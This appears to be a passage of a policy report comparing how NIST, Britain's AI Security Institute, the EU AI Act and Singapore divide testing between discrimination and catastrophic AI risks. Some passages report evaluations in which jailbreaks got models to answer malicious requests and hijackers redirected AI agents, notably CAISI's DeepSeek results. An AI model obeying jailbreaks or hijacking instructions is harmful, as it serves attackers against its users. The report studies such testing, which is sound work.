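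The dismissals of 2025 had more to do with how long staff had served than with what they worked on. In February, journalists reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who have fewer job protections because they are new to their posts. AISI was little more than a year old, so it was unusually exposed. The first round, in March, affected about 70 people, many of whom reportedly worked on the government's semiconductor programme. The dismissals threatened general measurement skills as well as expertise on advanced models, so they fit poorly with the theory that one kind of AI work pushed out the other.

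According to NIST's later figures, the number of AI posts rose from 81 to 93 between 2025 and 2026, while the number of other posts in the research account fell by 237, or 9%, including 120 in core measurement. But many posts had been vacant, so the fall did not necessarily mean fewer staff. NIST expected its non-AI research workforce to grow slightly in 2026, from 2,151 to 2,199 full-time staff.

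The request for 2027 includes 34 new AI posts, all intended to expand the centre. NIST lists them by title:

- 14 research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists
- two senior specialists in cyber offence
- 13 other technical staff, including computer, data and physical scientists
- five managers, analysts and administrators

Judging by their titles, none of the posts is for a social scientist, a lawyer or a specialist in housing or employment. The posts would therefore improve the centre's shared statistical work but would not add the other expertise that discrimination tests need.

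### Public attention

Public attention can affect budgets because legislators tend to spend on problems that worry voters. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether news about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by sex and political ideology. Participants were randomly divided into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. The fourth group, the control, read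 none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. These are the effects of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
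|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines reliably made existential risks seem more plausible. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but three of the four rows show no fall. The exception is the impact rating in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points. After adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The fall did not recur in the larger third study. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is small even if it is real.

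In the third study, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can raise both ratings, whereas an agency that hires a cyber specialist can't use the same salary to hire a sociologist. Participants also read five headlines once, while an official may hear from the same lobbyists for years. And an agency may respond to a few legislators or companies whose priorities differ from the public's. Even if news about catastrophe didn't change public concern about bias, it could still lead institutions to move money away from bias tests.

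### Two research communities

NIST recruits many of its advisers and reviewers from universities and laboratories, so divisions among researchers can carry over into its panels. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to remove papers that did not belong. Of the 6,442 left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both, so the two fields were almost the same size. Roytburg and Miller then mapped the links between the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection.

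Of the collaborations studied, 83.1% took place within either the safety or the ethics community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two communities is included in each community's count but only once in the total. If researchers had chosen their co-authors at random, about 50% of collaborations would have stayed within one community.

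The division may be less sharp than this suggests. The three percentages fit together exactly if every author belongs to one side or the other, but by Roytburg and Miller's count of search terms, 51% of these authors had a mixed record. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out authors with mixed records or to assign each of them to a side, and both choices would make the communities look further apart.

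Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. They state in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two, but their detailed results rank authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the ordinary tendency of a few prolific people to have many connections, and has little to do with safety and ethics in particular.

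The distance between safety and ethics researchers is a stronger sign of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were assigned at random.

A standards body should avoid recruiting by personal recommendation. Suppose it appoints a safety researcher, she recommends a co-author, and each new member then recommends another. If 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with each other, there is about a 40% chance that the next three people will all be safety researchers. The body should also avoid relying on the few people who know both sides, since they would soon be on every panel and their absence would leave a gap.

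Roytburg and Miller recommend mixed review panels for conferences, and a funding agency could do the same. If only safety researchers judge a proposal on loss of control, they may share its assumptions, which was the House leaders' complaint in 2023. An ethics researcher on that panel could ask who the test leaves out, and a security specialist on a bias panel could ask how a company might cheat. But neither community includes many housing lawyers or grid operators, so a balanced panel of AI researchers can still lack the knowledge a particular test needs.

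### The distraction argument

Fairness researchers often object that talk of catastrophe diverts money and attention from people AI is already hurting. Bristow and colleagues describe a more specific complaint, that the safety camp has been better organised, better at recruiting students and more successful at placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Some people in the safety camp dispute this imbalance.

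Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

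They accept that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They add that investment could also pay for work on present harms. The ChatGPT explanation is plausible, but talk of catastrophe may also have increased investment, despite the lack of evidence that it did.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that business leaders were powerful in policy debates long before anyone worried about AI catastrophe. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. This is a fair answer to the claim that worry about catastrophe gives executives their influence. However, a company can exaggerate a distant danger while playing down a present one, and the comparison with tobacco doesn't rule that out.

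They find little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Google's chief executive, for instance, publicly called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. They also think steering discussion this way would be risky, since frightening people about AI invites regulation. These examples show that companies respond to present scandals, but there are too few of them to establish what companies talk about most.

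They point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and job losses. This is their best evidence because it concerns what governments did, but it is out of date. NIST's budget request for 2027 directs all new AI money to the centre, and its stated purposes include cyber, chemical and biological threats but not bias.

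The second premise assumes that attention and resources are fixed. Swoboda and colleagues reject this, citing a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while concern about existential risk rose. But they accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias from training data, while someone worried about loss of control might think this would achieve little.

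One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. That is a reason to check the argument carefully. It holds up fairly well for public debate but less well for a single agency. Steady interest in AI ethics does not show how much interest there would have been without the attention to catastrophic risks. Even if attention to one risk does not reduce attention to the other, an agency's budget for a given year is close to fixed once Congress has passed it.

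### Did catastrophe enlarge the budget?

Some people argue the opposite, that fear of catastrophe brought NIST money it would never have received for work on bias alone. The recent budget requests fit this. AI was the only research programme the administration wanted to expand in 2027, and it justified the increase by citing the danger from powerful models and competition with China. On this view, funding the centre took no money from work on bias, and may even have brought in more, because the centre's supporters secured its funding themselves.

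There is also some evidence of a shared lobby. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories asked Congress to increase funding for NIST's AI work, including the centre (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and FAR.AI, which work on catastrophic risks; digital rights groups such as Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute; and Workday, which sells hiring software. But the letter did not mention bias or discrimination, and none of the main civil rights organisations signed it.

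The 2027 budget request would more than double the centre's budget but give NIST's other AI work about 2% more. Fear of catastrophe may well have increased total funding, but the increase has so far done little for people who want tests for discrimination, except through shared statistical guidance such as AI 800-3. The request is also weak evidence about the claim, because an administration hostile to work on bias might have refused to fund more of it even if the centre had never existed.

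On the available evidence, the centre's growth probably did not cause most of the cuts elsewhere at NIST, and nobody has shown whether it reduced spending on discrimination tests. The easiest way to find out would be for NIST to publish its spending on disparity tests each year, along with any staff transfers between ITL and the centre.

### Rules for dividing a budget

An agency can limit how much work on one harm crowds out work on the other without agreeing on which harm is worse. The example below splits an imaginary testing budget of $30 million, using illustrative amounts, and gives each part's purpose and a sign that it is failing.

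| Part of the budget | Amount | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for discrimination | $8 million | Money goes unspent, or nobody uses the results |
| Minimum for catastrophic risks | $8 million | Money goes unspent, or nobody uses the results |
| Shared infrastructure | $6 million | One team waits for access or buys its own tools |
| Reserve | $3 million | The same team receives it every year |
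| Open to either team | $5 million | The promised changes in decisions do not happen |

The minimums protect each kind of work from sudden shifts in interest. They should apply to money spent and tests completed, because appropriated money can go unspent, as a quarter of NIST's AI money did in 2025. They should also cover a few specialist posts, such as experts on hiring. The minimum that Congress set for 2026 was too broad to provide this protection, since NIST could have met it without running a single disparity test.

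The shared infrastructure budget covers secure data storage, computing, statistical advice and records of past tests. This is where the two kinds of work are most likely to help each other, but the team with urgent deadlines may take over the shared resources. A new Chinese model can appear on any day, and a study of hiring tools can always be delayed another week to make room for testing it. The agency should therefore record who uses the computers and how long each team waits, and guarantee each team some computing time.

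The reserve is for surprises, such as the release of Kimi K3 or a widely used benefits system starting to reject disabled applicants. If the hacking team draws on the reserve three years in a row, its work is no longer a surprise, so the agency should pay for it from the regular budget and restore the reserve.

Each team applying for the open money would state which decisions its test could change, and the agency would check a year later whether those decisions had changed. Mixed panels should judge the proposals. The agency should recruit panel members by open call, limit their terms, and reserve places for people who know the settings where the systems will be used. If the same few well-connected researchers keep reappearing, the call is not reaching enough people.

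## Choosing between one body and several

Reserving part of a budget for each harm works only if one organisation holds the money for both. A government can also create a separate body for catastrophic risks, as Britain has done, or write separate duties for the two harms into one law, as the European Union has. Useful questions for comparing these structures with NIST's are whether the testers know their subject, whom they answer to, how much work they repeat and which harms nobody tests for. Untested harms are the easiest to overlook, because a missing test produces no bad result to complain about.

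### Two units in one agency

The programmes of NIST's two units overlapped very little in 2026.

| | The centre | ITL |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | General ability; cyber, chemical and biological dangers; Chinese models; hijacking of AI agents | Face recognition; generative AI and deepfakes; ARIA; tests on private data through AITE |
| Guidance | Automated benchmarks, uplift, agent security | The AI RMF, early drafts of international standards |

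The centre's stated aims were largely commercial and strategic. In its March briefing, NIST listed them as the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, and the security of American systems. The centre also planned evaluation projects for healthcare, finance and education, after roundtables with the White House science office. Discrimination can do great damage in all three fields, and a hospital might well hesitate to buy a tool that nobody had tested on patients like its own. But the projects were meant to lower barriers to adoption, so they would probably include a disparity test only if buyers asked for one.

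ITL's face recognition tests show that one agency can do excellent work on discrimination alongside a security unit. The tests began long before the centre existed and have their own data and specialists. NIST appears to have no equivalent for hiring, lending or housing, so neither programme seems to cover those harms, even though both units belong to the same agency.

The arrangement saves work. The two units wrote their statistical guidance together, and one consortium of more than 290 organisations gives the agency outside partners. It also simplifies accountability, since Congress can ask a single director why one programme grew and the other did not. The drawback is that a single commerce secretary can redirect both units.

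### A body for security alone

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a much wider remit than it has now. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In some early work on bias, the institute reported in 2024 that a language model gave an imaginary teenager different career advice depending on how wealthy the teenager's parents were.

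On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse.

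Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He argued that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly improved over the previous 18 months. He wrote that his department was already addressing bias through other programmes. He also kept loss of control on the agenda, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves". The British institute therefore still covers most of what AI safety researchers worry about, while the published duties of its American counterpart omit loss of control.

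Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, replied that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. AI Now (2025), an American research group, objected to the government institute's closer ties with the defence ministry because advanced models can themselves create security risks when armed forces adopt them.

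Ministers presented the change as a clarification. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise, though it may fairly describe how most of the staff had spent their time. If so, the renaming ended little testing for discrimination, but Britain lost the prospect that a well-funded team with access to unreleased models would do more of it.

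The best argument for the narrow remit is expertise. The independent experts who drafted the EU's rules for advanced models held up the British institute as an example in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They credited its success to head-hunting, unusually high pay for a government body and fast recruitment, which had brought in people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A clear mission on dangerous capabilities probably helps to attract such people, though it does nothing to attract experts on employment law.

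### Who tests for discrimination in Britain?

Kyle named two programmes that would deal with bias instead. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that offered up to £400,000 in grants when the government launched it in 2023. It paid a few teams to develop remedies for bias and was never a standing test programme. The other was "AI assurance", the government's effort to build a market in independent checks on AI. In that market, an auditor tests a hiring tool if someone pays for it, usually the company that makes or uses the tool.

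One of the two public bodies with legal powers is the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act 2010. The Act covers age, sex, race, disability and other characteristics. The commission can investigate organisations it suspects of discrimination and take them to court, but it cannot fine them. It helped fund the case of a Black courier whom Uber Eats had removed from its platform after failed face recognition checks. The courier received a settlement in 2024. For years the commission's core budget of about £17 million had to cover all its equality and human rights work. The AI Security Institute has several times as much for AI alone.

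The data protection regulator, the ICO, has stronger powers. It can compel an organisation to undergo an audit, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2024 it published its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, with almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools had guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names. The audits looked mainly at how the companies handled data and whether they checked their own products for bias, which is useful but leaves the companies to measure that bias themselves.

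The National Physical Laboratory's work on police face recognition showed that it has the measurement skills, but it tests what a customer asks it to test. In that case, the regulator with the power to act heard of the bias long after the police did, which shows that separate bodies can fail to share findings.

Britain therefore has people who can punish discrimination and people who can measure it, but apparently no organisation with a standing duty to test widely used AI systems for it and publish the results. This gap is worse than NIST's, because a NIST official who wanted to test a hiring tool could ask a statistician at the same agency for help, while a British official would have to find a budget, a tester and a legal way to get the data.

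### One law with two tracks

The EU's AI Act mostly separates its rules on discrimination from its rules on catastrophe. Most of the discrimination rules apply to AI systems in "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing. Companies that supply such systems must manage risks to people's rights, examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and arrange for human oversight. National authorities enforce these duties. Equality bodies can ask for a system's documents and, if those are not enough to settle whether someone broke the law, ask the authority to organise a test.

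The second track covers the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs on it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises this track.

The two tracks have different timetables. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the maker of a hiring tool therefore has to start examining its data for bias 28 months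 after the developer of an advanced model has to start assessing whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Older equality and data protection laws apply to the hiring tool in the meantime, but they contain no comparable set of duties for testing AI.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

A developer can show that it meets the duties for general-purpose models by following a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its most disputed part was the list of risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk must assess.

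| Version | Risks on the compulsory list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | On the list, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | On a separate, optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

Rights groups thought even the early wording was too narrow. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted to remove the qualifiers "large-scale" and "illegal". CDT (2024) argued that "large-scale" could give lower priority to small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect, and that nobody yet knew exactly how "illegal" would apply to these models.

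The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept both words but gave useful examples, including the widespread use of a model in important automated decisions and a model that passed discriminatory patterns on to the many products other companies built with it. The drafters chose their five risks partly by asking whether a developer could assess each one in the model itself, before anyone built a product on it, so in December 2024 they thought discrimination met that condition.

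Three months later they moved it to the optional list. The four risks left on the compulsory list were weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The drafters gave three reasons. First, they wrote that other parts of the Act and other laws dealt better with the optional risks. Second, according to *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, they wanted to make compliance as easy as possible by following safety frameworks that many companies already used. Third, the Act defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a model can mark down older applicants without them.

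CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) gave the most detailed reply to the first reason. It went through the other laws and found gaps in each. A product built on an advanced model may not count as high-risk at all. If it does, its maker must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information, and the maker usually cannot retrain someone else's model. The duty to assess effects on fundamental rights covers public authorities and only some private companies. The EU's law on online platforms requires such assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

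Suppose a toolmaker builds a CV screener on a general-purpose model that favours younger applicants. Under the third draft, the model's developer had to record how it looked for bias in its training data, but did not have to share that record with the toolmaker. The toolmaker could still compare selection rates by age and switch to another model if the gap was large. CDT underrates this remedy. But if 50 toolmakers use the same model, they may each have to discover the same bias, whereas a single audit of the model with artificial CVs could find it at far lower cost. The two tests complement each other, because harm to applicants is still best measured in the finished tool, where the employer's own instructions and data also affect the results.

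The second reason is weak. The joint letter pointed out that only one of the company frameworks in question made a serious attempt to cover human rights, so copying them would inevitably omit discrimination. The letter's signatories included The Future Society, which works largely on the governance of advanced AI, as well as rights groups such as ARTICLE 19, so the two constituencies did not divide neatly into opposing camps, at least in this dispute.

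The third reason is the strongest, because the word "specific" is in the Act. In response, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) argued in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that a systemic risk can also result from the sheer number of people who use a model. They cited a public letter in which the politicians who had negotiated the Act rejected the drafters' reading. CDT added that some discrimination grows with a model's abilities. Researchers had found that larger language models could become more prejudiced against speakers of African American English even as they understood the dialect better. This is good evidence that the drafters' distinction fails in some cases, but it does not show that most discrimination depends on advanced abilities.

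Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, told Fortune (2025) that the negotiators' letter was strongly worded on the law's scope. The Commission reserved its position until the final draft. Hugging Face applied pressure from the other side, complaining in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft had entrenched two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk, which could disadvantage smaller companies.

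The AI Office partly retreated in the final text, which it published on 10 July 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025) and which no longer has a list labelled optional. A developer must draw up its own list of possible systemic risks, using examples that include risks to non-discrimination, and then analyse each one to decide whether it is systemic. If it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must set criteria for an acceptable level and hold the model back if the risk exceeds them. But a systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer can conclude that discrimination does not qualify and stop there, which it cannot do with the four compulsory risks.

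The chairs of the drafting groups continued to favour the narrow reading. In the statement they released with the final text, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They expected the duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. With a small staff, the AI Office is more likely to check the four risks that every developer must assess than to question why a developer left out another risk.

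### Singapore's joint exercises

Singapore tests for both kinds of harm without putting all the work in one office. Its AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and works with the government's digital regulator, IMDA. In late 2024 IMDA ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural bias with participants from nine Asian countries, some of them specialists in sociology, linguistics and culture. They prompted four language models in English and in their own languages, and elicited stereotypes in both. Engineers in one country would have struggled to write prompts that reflected prejudices in all nine.

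The institute has also led tests with foreign partners through the international network now called NAAIMES. The network has ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and the United States, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In one exercise, published in 2025, Singapore and its partners gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards.

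The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the language model that graded the answers varied in the same way, so speakers of each language had to check its grades. Like the earlier tests of GPT-4 in Zulu, this exercise was useful to both constituencies. In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those for cyberattacks, so each could use the skills it already had.

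These exercises have limits. The language test did not cover help with weapons of mass destruction, and the bias challenge found stereotypes but did not measure how often a real applicant would lose a job because of them. Participation is voluntary, and the partners can drop a subject that one of them finds awkward. Still, a small country can get far more testing this way than it could pay for alone.

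### When each structure works best

A single agency with two units suits a government with little money and few specialists. In the imaginary $30 million budget described earlier, $6 million paid for shared infrastructure, which left $24 million for everything else. If two separate bodies each had to buy their own, only $18 million would remain, a quarter less. But sharing does little for people worried about discrimination if the discrimination unit has no duty to test for it. And if the law protects only one unit, the other becomes the obvious place to cut. Each unit therefore needs written duties, a protected minimum budget and a published programme, so that outsiders can see when either stops doing part of its work.

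A specialised body makes more sense when the tests require secret information, early access to unreleased models and salaries well above the normal government scale, as tests for dangerous capabilities do. Before a government narrows such a body's remit, however, it should name who will take over the work the body drops, with what budget and what legal right to data. Neither of the programmes that Kyle named could compel an employer to hand over its hiring decisions. If ministers cannot say who would test a newly released model for age bias next month, and who would pay, the reform will leave that harm untested.

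Two legal tracks are better when a legislature can bind both the developers of models and the companies that use them, because the people who know most about each harm can then supervise it. The equality bodies' right to ask for a test is worth copying anywhere. The two tracks should start at about the same time, developers should have to give toolmakers their bias test results, and one authority should be responsible for harms that begin in a model but appear only in use. The EU has so far only partly met these conditions.

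NIST cannot adopt the European structure on its own, because it has no power to impose duties on anyone. If the United States copied Britain, it would need to find another federal body that can measure discrimination as well as ITL can. Keeping both units in NIST therefore seems the best available option, provided that Congress expands its 2020 instruction. That instruction tells NIST to support standards for bias testing. Congress would need to require NIST to run the tests as well, and fund that work, starting with hiring, lending and housing.

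## When the government changes the priorities: NIST from 2025

At the start of 2025, NIST had two sets of instructions on AI. One came from the 2020 Act, which only Congress could change, and the other from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which any later president could revoke.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended NIST's presidential instructions on both bias and dangerous capabilities. NIST kept the documents it had already written, and its website still offers the Generative AI Profile, which includes advice on harmful bias. AISI also survived, because the Commerce Department, not the revoked order, had set it up.

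Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a phrase that soon affected NIST's research.

### Safety and fairness go together

In March 2025, NIST sent new research agreements to the companies, universities and non-profits in AISI's consortium. Will Knight (2025) compared the old and new versions in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

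The old agreement had encouraged members to find and fix models that discriminated by gender, race, age or wealth. NIST dropped that provision, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. It also asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

NIST could do all this without Congress or a public consultation because it was only changing a contract. Members now knew from the new wording which results NIST was no longer asking for. The wording does not prove that any of them stopped studying fairness or safety, since most pay for their own research.

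In June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took "safety" out of the centre's name as well. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He kept cyber, biological and chemical threats among CAISI's duties but left out discrimination and loss of control.

### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

Between those two changes, on 23 April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on "disparate impact". American law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, such as rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. An employer whose height requirement excludes far more women than men may be liable for disparate impact, even without meaning to exclude women, if the job does not require that height.

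Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He argued that such rules push employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, which defeats the aim of treating people as individuals. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a rejected applicant can still sue. But the agencies that had the most reason to ask NIST for selection-rate tests are no longer interested in the results.

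The order did not mention NIST, and its effect on NIST's tests would depend on what each test measures. A selection-rate ratio measures impact, while an audit that sends a tool the same CV under different names measures unequal treatment, which the administration opposes. The administration might even welcome some findings, since the models favoured women and Black candidates in some of these audits. An official who wanted to keep discrimination on the agenda in 2026 could therefore propose these audits in the administration's own terms.

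Paired audits would miss a lot of discrimination, though. A tool that marks people down for an old graduation date gives the same score to two CVs that differ only in the name. Unless the tester thinks to vary the date, the harm to older applicants appears only when someone compares results for older and younger applicants.

The administration has applied its objection directly to AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". One target was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. According to the order, the law might force models to give false results in order to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This concern has a real basis, because a developer who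 equalises one error rate may have to accept more mistakes elsewhere. But it is an argument about how to respond to a gap between groups, and measuring the gap does not change the model's outputs.

### A framework still under revision

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan. One of its instructions, which NIST repeats on its website, was to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

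By early December 2026, more than 16 months later, NIST had not published a revised text. Its website still described the revision as in progress, so version 1.0, including its line about workforce diversity, remained the current framework.

The instruction does not name bias, fairness or discrimination, so it is hard to predict how much of the material on discrimination NIST will cut. If NIST reads the instruction narrowly, it would delete the line on workforce diversity and a few others, and leave "fair with harmful bias managed" among the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. If it reads the instruction broadly, it might also cut the warning that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", since "inequitable" is arguably a reference to equity.

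At a minimum, the 2020 Act requires the framework to define both fairness and bias, but it does not specify what kind of bias. NIST could satisfy the letter of the Act with a definition mostly about political slant.

The instruction does not change the wording on catastrophic risk, and NIST has kept adding to that part of the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. NIST has not announced a profile for employers, lenders or landlords on its framework page.

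### A second meaning of "bias"

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. The models should be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers. One of the order's examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers.

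In a December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, the budget office told agencies how to apply the principles. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain documents from the vendor, such as the model's acceptable use policy and a description of how it works, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies check compliance mostly through these documents, without a test or a pass mark.

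"Bias" in federal policy can therefore refer to two different faults. Suppose a model gives an older applicant's CV a low score and writes a more flattering speech for one political party than for the other. A disparity test would detect the low score but not the difference between the speeches. A tester could detect the second fault by requesting many pairs of speeches, changing only the party, and comparing their length, accuracy and tone.

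Tests for political bias and for discrimination between CVs use nearly the same statistics, and both need pairs. An auditor of CVs can hold the qualifications constant, but the facts about two parties' policies differ, so a model that treats the parties differently may simply be accurate. Someone therefore has to decide the right answer before the test for political bias, and in a government test that person works for politicians.

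The two meanings also overlap. The order's definition of "diversity, equity and inclusion" includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex, so a vendor whose model gives Black men lower scores could in principle violate it. But the definition also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts to be kept out of models. In its 2022 publication on bias, NIST treats human and systemic bias as two of the three main causes of unfair AI. The order does not govern NIST's research, but a NIST scientist who read it might reasonably hesitate to propose a study of either kind of bias.

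### The DeepSeek evaluation

The Action Plan also asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks measured ability or security.

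In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets around a model's safeguards. The American models answered 8% of them. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey a hijacker's instructions. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models.

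"Four times as many" is less informative than "94% against 8%". A fourfold rise could be from 2% of answers to 8%, which most users would never notice, or from 20% to 80%, which would make the model useless on the subject. Anyone deciding whether to use the model needs both rates.

The narrower problem with the test is its construct validity. The test measured agreement with the Chinese government's narratives, so its results can support the claim that DeepSeek's models lean towards that government's views, but not that the American models are neutral. The American models might repeat misleading claims from the US government or either American party, and the test would not count them. A test of ideological bias in general would need narratives from several governments and parties, and reviewers who disagreed about politics.

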